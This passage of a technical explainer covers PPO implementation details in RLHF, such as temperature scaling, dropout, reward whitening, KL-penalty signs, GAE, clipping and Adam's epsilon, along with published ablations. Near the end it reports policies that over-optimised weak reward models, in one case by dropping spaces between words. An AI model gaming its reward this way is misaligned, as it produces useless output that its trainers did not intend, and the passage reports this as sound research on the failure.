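When the program later computes the probability of a sampled answer, it must again divide the logits by the sampling temperature of 0.7. Otherwise it records 80% for a token that the policy picks 88% of the time, and the updates apply to a distribution that the policy doesn't sample from. The division is one line in OpenAI's code. Hugging Face's engineers left it out in what they called an informal test, and found that KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated. They gave no figures,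 so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Dropout

Many neural networks train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of internal values on each pass so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. This is useful in ordinary training, where each pass is independent, but PPO compares two passes. It divides a token's probability under the current policy by the probability recorded when the policy generated the token, and limits how far this ratio can move from 1.

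Before the first update, the policy samples tokens and rescores them with identical weights, so the ratio of the two probabilities should be exactly 1. With dropout on, each pass switches off different values. A token might have a probability of 0.30 when sampled and 0.37 when rescored, which gives a ratio of 1.23. Under the usual limit of 0.2, PPO stops raising the probability of a good token once its ratio passes 1.2, so it would not raise this one even though the policy has not learned anything yet. Another token may start at 0.8 just as randomly. Dropout also adds noise to the KL penalty, because it makes the policy appear to differ from a reference model that is still its exact copy.

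Ziegler and colleagues wrote in their 2019 paper that they trained the policy without dropout, but they didn't explain why, so a reader who didn't know PPO well could easily have taken it for a preference. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off for SFT and the reward model too, for consistency.

The fault is easy to detect if you know which statistics to check. TRL logs the mean and variance of the ratio, and Hugging Face says the mean should stay around 1.0. The variance is probably the better guide here, since random errors in both directions can cancel out in the mean.

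### Long prompts and a single space

Prompts have a length limit as well. Huang and colleagues, following OpenAI, allowed 512 tokens for the subreddit, the title, the post and the closing cue "TL;DR:", which asks for the summary. When a prompt is too long, their program deletes everything after the last line break in the post and keeps the cue. This shortened one of their examples from 519 tokens to 449. Simply cutting the last seven tokens would have removed the cue, leaving nothing in the prompt to ask for a summary.

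This method can remove information that the summary needs. If the student's post were too long and she asked about the lock only in her final paragraph, the summary could not mention her question. The reward model would receive the same shortened post, so omitting the question would not lower the summary's score.

The cue at the end of the prompt must not end with a space, and the summary must begin with one. GPT-2 and related models use different tokens for a word with a space before it and the same word without one, and most words in ordinary text have the space. A prompt that ends in a space is therefore an unusual starting point for the model, though Huang and colleagues report only that it can cause "weird generation issues". They add a space to the front of every summary in the SFT and preference data, so that the boundary between prompt and summary is consistent throughout.

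### What current libraries do by default

A library can now supply some of these settings, but not always through its defaults. In TRL's PPO trainer, which Hugging Face now keeps in an experimental module, the default temperature is 0.7 and the default answer length is 53 tokens. That length comes from the longest Reddit summary in one dataset and would cut a chatbot off after a few sentences. By default, the trainer has no stop token and no penalty for a missing EOS. Hugging Face recommends the penalty and turned on both in its own benchmark, where a judge based on GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the SFT model. Newcomers get both settings if they copy the benchmark command, but otherwise they have to know to turn them on.

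Other libraries have more PPO tricks built in. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists reading the reward only at the end-of-text token first among its PPO tricks. The paper's comparison marks OpenRLHF and TRL as having such tricks, and DeepSpeed-Chat and ColossalChat as lacking them. The comparison comes from a competitor and doesn't list the missing tricks, but it suggests that in 2024 a team's chances of success with PPO still depended on its choice of library.

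By default, verl, a library that began at ByteDance, samples at a temperature of 1.0 with top-k and top-p filtering off, and stops at the EOS token. At that temperature, forgetting to divide the logits by the temperature does no harm. The verl function that computes advantages ignores every token after EOS. According to a comment in the code, it came from TRL's PPO trainer.

Padding remains the least settled of these choices. TRL also has a trainer for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a newer method that replaces the value head with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. Its code, in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, is written for left padding and imports a function for switching dropout off. If a model has no padding token, the code uses EOS instead. It does the same for the reward model, whose score it takes from the last token that isn't padding. EOS then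 counts as padding, so the score isn't taken from it. This does no harm if the people who trained the reward model followed the same convention, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether they did.

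## How are the reward, the KL penalty and the value head kept in balance?

Every PPO update combines the reward model's score, the KL penalty and the value head's predictions. These come from different networks and have different scales, so one can easily dominate the others. Many of the details that outsiders recovered from OpenAI's code rescale or limit one of these quantities. The example of a single short answer shows where each one enters.

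The example answer comes from Hugging Face's 2023 post and uses the same phrase as the token-position example above. The prompt is "usually", and the policy has written three tokens after it. The post gives each token's log-probability under the reference model and under a policy after a little training.

| Token | Reference model | Policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 |
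| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | 0.6351 |

In plain probabilities, "would" has risen from 2.1% to 3.9% and the comma has fallen from 3.6% to 2.6%, while "he" has hardly moved.

### From one score to three rewards

The reward model gives the whole answer a score of 0.4. The program charges the KL penalty token by token, and adds the score only at the last token:

$$r_t = -\beta\,\big(\log \pi(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big) + \big[\text{score, if } t \text{ is the last token}\big].$$

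The 2019 style tasks started with $\beta$ at 0.15, so the comma gets a reward of 0.050, "he" gets 0.006, and "would" gets 0.4 minus 0.095, or 0.305. The first two tokens receive a small bonus because the policy gives them a lower probability than the reference model does. A negative difference is normal for a single token, but the average over many sampled answers, which the KL divergence measures, cannot be negative. In the first batch the policy is still an exact copy of the reference model, so all the differences are zero and the score is the only reward.

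Hugging Face's post leaves out the minus sign in this calculation. It multiplies each difference by $\beta$ and adds the result to the score, which would give −0.050, −0.006 and 0.495. Ziegler and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all subtract the term. With the wrong sign, "would", the token on which the policy has drifted furthest, gains 0.095 when it should lose 0.095, so training rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model. Along with the two misprinted reward-model losses, this makes three missing minus signs in documents that newcomers were likely to learn from.

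A library's documentation doesn't always settle the question. The page for *get_rewards_ppo*, a function in torchtune, a library built on PyTorch, describes one of its outputs as the KL divergence "scaled by kl_coeff" but doesn't give the sign. To find the sign, a user has to read the source or pass in three numbers and check the output.

### What a score of 0.4 means

The coefficient $\beta$ converts differences in log-probability into units of reward. At $\beta = 0.15$, the penalty subtracts 0.15 from the score of an answer that the policy makes 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does (a difference of 1 in log-probability). Whether that is a large penalty depends on how widely the scores are spread. If one reward model's scores vary twice as much as another's, the same $\beta$ restrains the policy half as much.

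Reward models trained on the same data differ in both their average score and their spread. Huang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four random seeds. Its average score on the validation pairs was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds. Within a run, scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with 1.9 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They used a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.05 for every model size, so a summary scoring one standard deviation above average could offset the penalty on 27 units of KL divergence under the smaller model and 38 under the larger one.

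The 2019 code removes this variation with two numbers, a gain $g$ and a bias $b$, and the final score is $g$ times the raw score plus $b$. To find them, the program asks the original language model to answer a sample of prompts, scores the answers, and measures their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It then sets

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma},$$

so that the scores of the untrained model's answers have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the raw scores had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The gain would be 0.5 and the bias −1.5, and a raw score of 3.8 would become the 0.4 in the example. That number now has a meaning, since it puts the answer 0.4 standard deviations above what the model wrote before training. The code makes this adjustment twice, before and after it trains the reward model.

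OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project changed the convention by adjusting only the reward model's bias, so that the human-written summaries in the dataset scored 0 on average. Huang and colleagues do the same by scoring every post and reference summary in the SFT dataset and storing the mean as a bias in the reward model's last layer. A score of 0 then means that a summary is rated as good as the average human-written one, but the spread of the scores isn't fixed.

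The change also affects the penalty of −1 for an answer without a proper ending. In 2019, −1 was one standard deviation below the original model's average, so most answers would have scored lower if left unfinished. In the 2020 convention, it is one unit below the average human summary, so the SFT summary at −3.4 could score less than an unfinished one. Copying the −1 from one paper and the normalisation from the other gives a combination that possibly neither OpenAI team tested.

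Published values of $\beta$ have the same problem. OpenAI used 0.15 as a starting value for the style tasks and 0.05 for summaries, while Anthropic used 0.001, according to Zheng and colleagues. Nobody can tell which team constrained its policy most tightly without knowing the spread of the reward scores in each project.

### Whitening the rewards

OpenAI's 2019 program rescales the rewards a second time during PPO. For each minibatch, the part of the batch used in one update, it subtracts the mean of the per-token rewards, divides by their standard deviation, and adds the mean back, so the standard deviation becomes 1 and the mean is unchanged.

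Applied to the three rewards alone, which have a mean of 0.120 and a standard deviation of 0.132, this gives −0.416, −0.745 and 1.522. The total is still 0.361, but the gaps between the rewards are more than seven times as wide, and two small positive rewards have become negative. In practice the mean and standard deviation come from thousands of tokens, so a single answer has little influence on them.

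OpenAI's reason for adding the mean back isn't in the paper or the post. One likely reason is that if the average reward per token is positive, subtracting it everywhere penalizes each additional token and so favors shorter answers regardless of quality. The 2019 style tasks avoided this problem because the policy always generated 24 tokens, but chatbot answers vary from a word to several pages.

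Zheng and colleagues tested two other ways of rescaling. Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum and leaves the mean alone. Reward normalisation and clipping subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and cuts off anything beyond a chosen limit:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma(r)},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right).$$

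The PPO-max recipe normalises and clips the scores using the mean and variance of past batches, then subtracts the KL penalty. OpenAI's 2019 program subtracts the penalty first and then whitens the result. The order changes the effect of the KL coefficient $\beta$. In PPO-max, $\beta$ weights the penalty against scores whose standard deviation is always about 1. The 2019 program scales the score and the penalty by the same factor, so their relative weight stays the same. Someone told only to "normalise the rewards" could reasonably do either.

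The whitening function is only six lines long, but it still caused trouble. One reader asked in the comments under Hugging Face's post whether the code should divide by the last term instead of multiplying by it. Multiplying is correct, because the function it calls, rsqrt, already returns one divided by the square root. Moving from TensorFlow to PyTorch caused a second problem, because OpenAI's TensorFlow function divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values, $n$, while PyTorch's divides by $n-1$ by default. For the post's example of nine rewards between 1.2 and 2.0, the variance is 0.067 by the first method and 0.075 by the second, and the smallest reward becomes 0.05 or 0.14 respectively. With 1,024 answers of 24 tokens the difference is negligible, but an engineer who checks a new program against OpenAI's on a small batch will find that the results don't match and may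 look for a bug elsewhere.

### Which token gets the credit?

The program now has three rewards and needs an advantage for each token. Nearly every implementation uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE). It starts from an error at each token, which compares what the value head expected before the token with what it expects afterwards plus any reward that arrived in between. Writing $V_t$ for the prediction just before token $t$,

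$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards, and $\lambda$ controls how much later errors count towards earlier tokens. No reward can arrive after the last token, so the next prediction counts as 0. In this example, we assume that the value head predicts 0.1 before the comma, 0.2 before "he" and 0.3 before "would", and we use $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, as in Huang and colleagues' reproduction.

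| Token | Reward | $V$ before | $V$ after | Error $\delta$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.255 |
| he | 0.006 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.106 | 0.111 |
| would | 0.305 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Programs compute the advantages from the bottom of the table up. The advantage of "would" is its own error, 0.005. For "he" it is 0.106 plus 0.95 times 0.005, or 0.111, and for the comma it is 0.150 plus 0.95 times 0.111, or 0.255. Most of the reward came with "would", but the value head had already predicted nearly all of it, so the credit goes to the comma and "he", which raised the prediction.

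Setting $\lambda$ to 0 would leave only the errors, 0.150, 0.106 and 0.005. These estimates would be steady, but only as accurate as the value head. Setting it to 1 would give 0.261, 0.111 and 0.005, which is the actual reward still to come minus the prediction. These estimates would not depend on later predictions, but they would include all the noise of the sampled answer. With only three tokens the choice hardly matters. In a 30-token summary, an error at the last token is multiplied by 0.95 twenty-nine times before it reaches the first token, which leaves 23% of it. The estimates for early tokens therefore depend heavily on the value head raising its predictions for a good answer before the end.

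There is less choice over the discount factor $\gamma$. Reinforcement learning for games often sets it slightly below 1, so that a reward now is worth more than the same reward later. In RLHF the score arrives only at the end of the response. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the score would be discounted to 59% of its value at the first token of a 53-token summary, and the policy could get a higher return by finishing sooner. OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 1, and later work on summarisation did the same.

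Zheng and colleagues' derivation of GAE also has a misprint in one intermediate line, where the sum of errors starts one token too late. A program written from that line would give the comma credit for what happened at "he". Their final formula is right.

The same calculation produces the value head's training targets. Each token's target is its return, which is its advantage plus the value head's earlier prediction. The returns are 0.355 for the comma, 0.311 for "he" and 0.305 for "would".

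### Where the value head starts

These advantages depend on assumed predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but the value head is untrained at the start. OpenAI's 2019 program sets all the weights in the value head's last layer to zero, so it predicts exactly 0 for any text. The advantages in the example would then be 0.331, 0.296 and 0.305. All three tokens get about the same credit, and the update makes the whole answer more likely. This is crude but sensible while the value head has no basis for telling tokens apart.

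Initialising the value head to predict 0 works only if the reward model's scores are centred near 0. If the reward model's bias were off by 50, a bad answer might score 49 and a good one 51, and every token in both answers would get a large positive advantage. The value head's initialisation and the reward model's normalisation therefore have to match, even though they are in different files.

In the 2020 project, OpenAI started the value network as a copy of the reward model, and Huang and colleagues did the same. They cite earlier work that found this gives the policy better early updates and reduces its drift. But the copy inherits the reward model's meaningless outputs at tokens before EOS. With those outputs, the value network's prediction for the summary ending "leave me alone?" would jump by about 2.1 at "alone" and again at the question mark, and those two tokens would get far more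 credit than the whole summary's reward of 0.65. Over the run, the network learns to predict the final reward, and so becomes a kind of reward model that works at every token.

Zheng and colleagues raised the same objection, that scoring a finished answer is a different task from judging each step. They tried initializing the value model from the reward model and from the SFT model with a random last layer. The two versions differed mainly early in training and converged to similar results. Training was more stable when they first trained only the value model until its prediction error was close to zero. PPO-max includes this step.

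### Whitening the advantages

The program also whitens the advantages before using them, this time leaving their mean at zero. For the three tokens alone, the mean is 0.124 and the standard deviation is 0.103, so advantages of 0.255, 0.111 and 0.005 become 1.28, −0.12 and −1.16.

Whitening reverses the update for "would". Its advantage was slightly positive because it turned out marginally better than the value head had predicted, but it did less well than the other tokens in the minibatch, so after whitening the update pushes its probability down. With thousands of tokens in the minibatch, the mean is usually nearer zero and fewer tokens change sign. Whitening keeps the size of the updates steady from one batch to the next, even if the reward model's scores drift upwards or the value head is temporarily far off. The drawback is that downward pushes balance upward ones even in a batch where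 every answer was good.

The returns must be computed before the advantages are whitened, and verl does the two steps in that order on consecutive lines. In the other order, the comma's return would be 1.28 + 0.1 = 1.38, for an answer whose entire reward was 0.361. The value head would train towards 1.38, the next batch's advantages would be wrong as a result, and the program would report no error.

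### The clipped loss

With an advantage for each token, the program can update the policy. Writing $\rho_t$ for the ratio of a token's current probability to the one recorded when the policy wrote the answer, PPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

with $\varepsilon$ usually at 0.2, so that the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

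Before the first update, all the ratios are 1 and the clip has no effect. OpenAI's 2019 program goes through each batch four times and makes one update per pass, so the clip begins to matter on the second pass. Suppose by then the comma has become 27% more likely. Its ratio is 1.27, so the first term inside the minimum is 1.27 × 1.28 = 1.63, and the second is 1.2 × 1.28 = 1.54. The minimum is 1.54, which doesn't change if the comma's probability rises further, so the comma stops contributing to the update. For "would", which has an advantage of −1.16, the downward push stops once the ratio falls below 0.8.

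The clip removes a token's gradient only when its probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. If "would" had instead become 30% more likely, because of changes that the update made for other tokens, the two terms would be −1.51 and −1.39. The minimum is −1.51, which still depends on the ratio, so the loss would keep pushing the probability of "would" back down.

This also means the clip doesn't guarantee a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. It stops a token's own loss term from pushing its ratio further past the limit, but all tokens share the same weights, so an update that helps one token can push another's ratio past the limit. In a log that Hugging Face recorded from OpenAI's program, the largest ratio early in training was 1.23 and the smallest was 0.74.

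The clip and the KL penalty restrain the policy relative to different models. The clip compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so the comparison resets with every batch. The KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which stays frozen for the whole run. Many small steps, each within the clip, can still take the policy far from where it started, and only the KL penalty discourages this.

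### Limiting the value head

The value head trains on the squared difference between its prediction and the return. OpenAI's 2019 program also clips this update. It computes a second version of the new prediction, limited to within 0.2 of the old one, and uses whichever version has the larger error.

For the comma, the old prediction was 0.1 and the return was 0.355. If the new prediction reaches 0.35, it is clipped to 0.3. The loss uses the clipped value because its error is larger. That value no longer depends on the network's weights, so the value head stops training on this token until the next batch. The value head moves towards its target in steps of about 0.2.

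Whether a step of 0.2 is small or large depends on the scale of the rewards. On the normalised scale of 2019, it is a fifth of a standard deviation. Huang and colleagues print one summary that scored 4.5. If the limit held exactly, a value head starting from zero would need more than twenty batches to reach that score, a minor delay in a run of about 2,000. With raw scores around 50, it would need about 250 batches, an eighth of the run. The same 0.2 limits the policy's ratio, which, unlike a value prediction, has no units.

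Huang and colleagues also multiply the value loss by 0.1 before adding it to the policy loss. The 2020 summarisation paper's paragraph on PPO omits this number, among others.

### A penalty coefficient that adjusts itself

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end with quite different KL divergences from the reference model. Runs that diverge further usually have higher reward, so comparing the rewards of two such runs is a poor way to compare their methods. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ automatically to reach it.

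After each batch, the controller measures how far the KL divergence is from the target, as a fraction of the target, and limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then changes $\beta$ in proportion. In the 2019 code,

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)\cdot \frac{n}{H}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of answers in the batch and $H$ is a constant, the horizon. For the style tasks the target was 6 and the horizon 10,000. With continuations of 24 tokens, a divergence of 6 means that each token is on average about 1.3 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

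Suppose the KL divergence reaches 12, twice the target. The fraction is 1, which the limit reduces to 0.2. With a batch of 512, $\beta$ rises by 0.2 times 0.0512, or about 1%, from 0.15 to 0.1515. If the divergence stayed at 12, $\beta$ would take about 68 updates to double. A divergence of 60 would give the same 1% rise, since anything more than 20% above the target counts as 20%. The controller corrects a slow drift over hundreds of batches well, but can do little about a sudden jump.

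The paper's formula for the controller has a fixed constant of 0.1 in place of $n/H$. The two nearly match for the style tasks, where a batch size of 1,024 makes $n/H$ 0.1024, but not for summarisation, which used batches of 512. With $n/H$, the controller's speed depends on the number of answers. At 1,024 answers a batch, $\beta$ rises by 2% per update and doubles after 34 updates, which again takes about 35,000 answers. With the paper's formula, halving the batch size makes the controller react twice as fast per answer.

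Hugging Face's post mistakenly describes the controlled quantity as the divergence between the current policy and the previous one. In Ziegler and colleagues' formula it is the divergence from the original language model, and PyTorch's documentation for its version of the controller likewise refers to "the newest policy and the initial policy". The two are easy to confuse because PPO has a variant that replaces the clip with a penalty on the divergence between successive policies. A program that followed the post's description would measure a much smaller divergence. In the logs from OpenAI's program, the policy moved by about 0.0004 per token during an update, or 0.01 over a whole answer, compared with a target of 6. With a measurement that far below the target, the controller would cut $\beta$ by 2% after every batch and remove nearly all of the penalty within a few hundred batches.

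The adaptive controller also makes the missing minus sign more dangerous. Without the minus sign, the penalty becomes a bonus. When the divergence rises, the controller raises $\beta$, which increases the bonus and drives the divergence higher. With a fixed coefficient, the same error would make the policy drift more slowly.

verl still offers both a fixed and an adaptive coefficient, and its code refers readers to the 2019 paper for the second. Few people now seem to use it. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course, practice has gone back to a small fixed $\beta$, or to no penalty at all in many recipes for reasoning models. Hugging Face deleted the controller when it rewrote its TRL library. A widely used detail can therefore lose its importance within a few years, and a newcomer who works from the 2019 list may spend time on a mechanism that its former users have dropped.

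Lambert also points to open-instruct, a public training codebase that sets $\beta$ at 0.05 and applies the penalty directly in the loss instead of the reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the two placements in a single framework, and suggest that methods such as GRPO may choose their KL formula for how well it estimates the divergence, although its purpose is to shape the update. In the example, when the penalty is part of the reward, the 0.095 that "would" loses also passes through GAE, and lowers the advantage of "he" by 0.091 and that of the comma by 0.086. Earlier tokens are therefore penalized for later drift unless the value head predicted it. When the penalty is in the loss, each token is penalized only for its own difference from the reference model. A method without a value head has no GAE to carry the penalty backwards, though it could still include the penalty in the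 answer's total reward.

### The same ε in two libraries

Hugging Face's engineers had matched all of this, but their program still didn't behave like OpenAI's. To find out why, they recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's program, fed them to their own, and compared the first two passes of training. The cause was the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes.

Both programs used Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients and weights with large ones move by similar amounts. Adam adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. This constant is also called $\varepsilon$ but is unrelated to PPO's clip. Both averages start at zero, so they are too close to zero in the first steps, and Adam corrects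 for this. The 2014 paper by Kingma and Ba that introduced Adam gives two forms of the update. The main algorithm corrects the averages before adding $\varepsilon$. A faster version moves the correction into the learning rate and adds $\varepsilon$ to the square root of the uncorrected average. PyTorch uses the main algorithm, and TensorFlow uses the faster version.

Written in the same form, the two denominators are

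$$\text{PyTorch: } \sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon\sqrt{1-b^t}, \qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon,$$

where $v_t$ is the running average of squared gradients, $t$ counts the steps, and $b$ is its decay rate, normally 0.999. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.00001 in both, PyTorch's constant is effectively about 0.0000003 at the first step, a thirtieth of TensorFlow's. After 100 steps it is still under a third, and after 1,000 steps about 80%.

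The difference hardly matters for a weight with a large gradient. At the first step, a gradient of 0.001 moves the weight about 1.3 times as far in PyTorch as in TensorFlow, and a gradient of 0.000001 moves it about 29 times as far. Weights that barely affect the loss therefore move noticeably from the start in PyTorch, while TensorFlow's larger constant holds them nearly still. The two libraries differ most in the early steps, which is also when the learning rate is highest, because OpenAI's program reduces it steadily towards zero.

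| Early in training | OpenAI (TensorFlow) | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the policy that wrote the batch | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the policy moved about six times as far, as measured by KL, and ratios hit the clip 4.4 times as often. One token became 1.8 times as likely in two passes, well above the supposed limit of 1.2. When Hugging Face's engineers wrote their own Adam in TensorFlow's form, the figures were close to OpenAI's. This is unusually clean evidence for an RLHF detail because the data were identical and only the optimiser changed, but it covers only the first updates of one setup.

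The effect on a finished model is less certain. With the smallest GPT-2, the two optimisers performed about equally well. With GPT-2 XL, about twelve times as large, PyTorch's version made visibly more aggressive updates, and with one random seed the KL divergence from the reference model spiked to 17.5, which the engineers took as a sign of over-optimisation. They also suspected that larger early steps lead to larger KL penalties in the next batch, and that this might explain the negative KL values other users reported, but they didn't test either idea.

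Each library follows a formula from the same paper, and neither has a bug. OpenAI's 2019 paper names the optimiser and the learning rates, but a reader could copy every number in it and still train with different updates. The 25 details that Huang and colleagues published five months later don't mention the discrepancy either, and their settings just give an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001. A warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises over the first steps, should hide much of the effect. Zheng and colleagues used one over the first tenth of their training for both the policy and the value model. The 2019 program had no warm-up in the style tasks, and its KL controller could have responded to a spike to 17.5 only by raising $\beta$ 2% at a time.

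## Which of the details turned out to matter?

Lists like Huang and colleagues' 25 details include both a padding rule and a clipping limit, but don't show which details a run can do without. Researchers test this with ablations, in which they retrain the model with one component removed or changed. Each ablation takes a PPO run or a good part of one, so a team can do only some of them. The main published ablations date from 2023 and 2024 and used models of up to 13 billion parameters.

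### What kept a run from collapsing

Zheng and colleagues started from the ordinary PPO implementation whose answers had collapsed into fixed patterns. They changed its components on a 7-billion-parameter model and tracked answer length, perplexity and KL divergence. Most runs used a random subset of Chinese prompts, and the team stopped each run once they had seen enough to compare methods, so the results are better evidence about stability than about the quality of the final answers.

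| Change | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | Same course as without it |
| Normalising and clipping rewards | Stable for a time, with signs of a later collapse |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Much the same as for rewards |
| KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 | Lasting stability |
| Bonus for an uncertain policy (entropy bonus) | Lasting stability, but only with exact settings |
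| Different limits on PPO's probability ratio | Little effect |
| Clipping the overall gradient | No clear effect |
| Starting from a model without supervised fine-tuning | Severe loss of language ability |

The first result contradicts Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who had found that reward scaling helped in other uses of PPO. With rewards clipped tightly, at a limit of 0.3, the run looked stable, but the warning metrics kept rising, and the team expected it to collapse with longer training.

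Only a penalty on the policy itself gave lasting stability. With the KL penalty, the answers improved considerably while the policy's divergence from the SFT model stayed close to zero. The entropy bonus could work equally well, but changing its clipping limit by 10% made training collapse, so Zheng and colleagues recommended the KL penalty.

They also warned against combining too many stabilisers. When they limited rewards, advantages and the value head together, the limits on advantages and on the value head interfered with each other. Training converged with either scaled rewards and a clipped value loss, or normalised and clipped rewards and advantages.

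### PPO-max in other hands

PPO-max, the recipe that came out of these experiments, combines normalised rewards, a KL penalty and a pretrained value model. It also clips the value loss and the gradient, and mixes in some pretraining text because plain PPO had lowered the model's scores on a Chinese multiple-choice exam. The pairing of normalised rewards with a clipped value loss was not one of the two combinations that converged in the appendix. The KL penalty may have made the difference, but the report gives no reason for the choice.

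Zheng and colleagues ran PPO-max for 10,000 steps without a collapse. On English prompts that invited harmful answers, human judges preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5% of the time, with the rest presumably ties. On ordinary requests the margin was narrower, at 44% to 30%. The whole recipe beat supervised fine-tuning, but we can't tell from these comparisons which parts were responsible, because no judge compared PPO-max with a version that lacked one of them.

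In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) describe how they tried to train their own models with PPO at SaluteDevices, a company in Moscow. When they normalised rewards with a running mean and standard deviation, as PPO-max does, training often diverged suddenly. Whitening the advantages in each batch worked much better because it kept the size of the updates nearly constant.

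Whitening rescales advantages to the same spread however small they are, which caused a problem late in training. Advantages of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, exactly as 1, 0 and −1 do. Once the reward stops rising, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and whitening enlarges them until the model deteriorates. Kutalev and Markoff had to stop training early or lower the learning rate.

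Their setup differed from the Fudan team's in ways that could explain the divergence. To save memory, they stored three of the four models as small sets of extra weights on top of the SFT model. Their reward model was also trained on answers from other language models, and an early version agreed with annotators on only 56% of pairs written by their own model, barely better than chance. The published recipe had still failed in their laboratory, and they had to experiment to find out why.

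### Twelve runs of the same program

Huang and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds each. They used a learning rate of 3e-6 throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate rate at every stage. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries of their best 6.9-billion-parameter model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

All twelve PPO runs used the same program, which included every item on the team's list, but two of the four smallest models still over-optimised. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. A summary had at most 53 tokens, so at a divergence of 85 each token was on average at least five times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The policy had learned to leave out the spaces between words.

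PPO had optimized its objective successfully. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, but these two runs still had a higher total than the healthy ones. The fault was probably in the reward model. The 1-billion-parameter reward models ranked 63% of validation pairs correctly, not far below the 67% of the 2.8-billion-parameter ones. But when Huang and colleagues checked how often each agreed with GPT-3.5, the smaller models agreed only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% for the larger ones. GPT-3.5 also judged the finished summaries, so the low win rate partly reflects this disagreement, although text without spaces would have lost with any judge.

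Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem with their reward model from step 200 of 1,000, which was accurate enough but failed in PPO. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers to the same prompt gets the higher score. PPO also uses the size of the difference and compares scores between prompts. As Kutalev and Markoff point out, a reward model may give 1 to a very good answer to one prompt and 100 to a mediocre answer to another, and its training loss would not correct this. Two equally accurate reward models can therefore produce very different policies.

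Zheng and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone is not a sufficient test of a reward model, but they did not name a better one. Someone who looked only at the accuracy curve would sensibly stop training at 200 steps and save four-fifths of the computation. A newcomer can follow a checklist to train a reward model at a given learning rate for a given number of steps, but somebody still has to try a particular checkpoint in PPO to know whether it is ready.

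Reward whitening was the only PPO detail that Huang and colleagues tested by training with and without it. GPT-3.5 liked the summaries less with whitening, but they were also shorter, and its preference for the PPO models' summaries rose with length. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so the visible effect of whitening was on length. Either GPT-3.5 simply likes longer summaries, or longer ones are better because they cover more of the post.

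### Five codebases and eight choices

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington compared their PPO code with earlier open codebases. They were training Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model. The earlier codebases were Quark, which trains models to unlearn unwanted behaviour; Rainier and Crystal, two related projects on reasoning; FG-RLHF, which uses fine-grained human feedback; and AlpacaFarm, which simulates human feedback with language models.

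| Detail | Quark | Rainier/Crystal | FG-RLHF | AlpacaFarm | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model starts from reward model | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EOS trick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Normalises answer scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Whitens per-token rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whitens advantages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusts KL coefficient during training | Yes | No | No | No | No |
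| Limits the KL term | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Samples several answers per prompt | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Whitening the advantages is the only detail in the table that all five programs share. Each program was good enough for its team's research, so most of the other details can't be strict requirements. However, the teams worked on different tasks, and a missing detail may have hurt some programs' performance.

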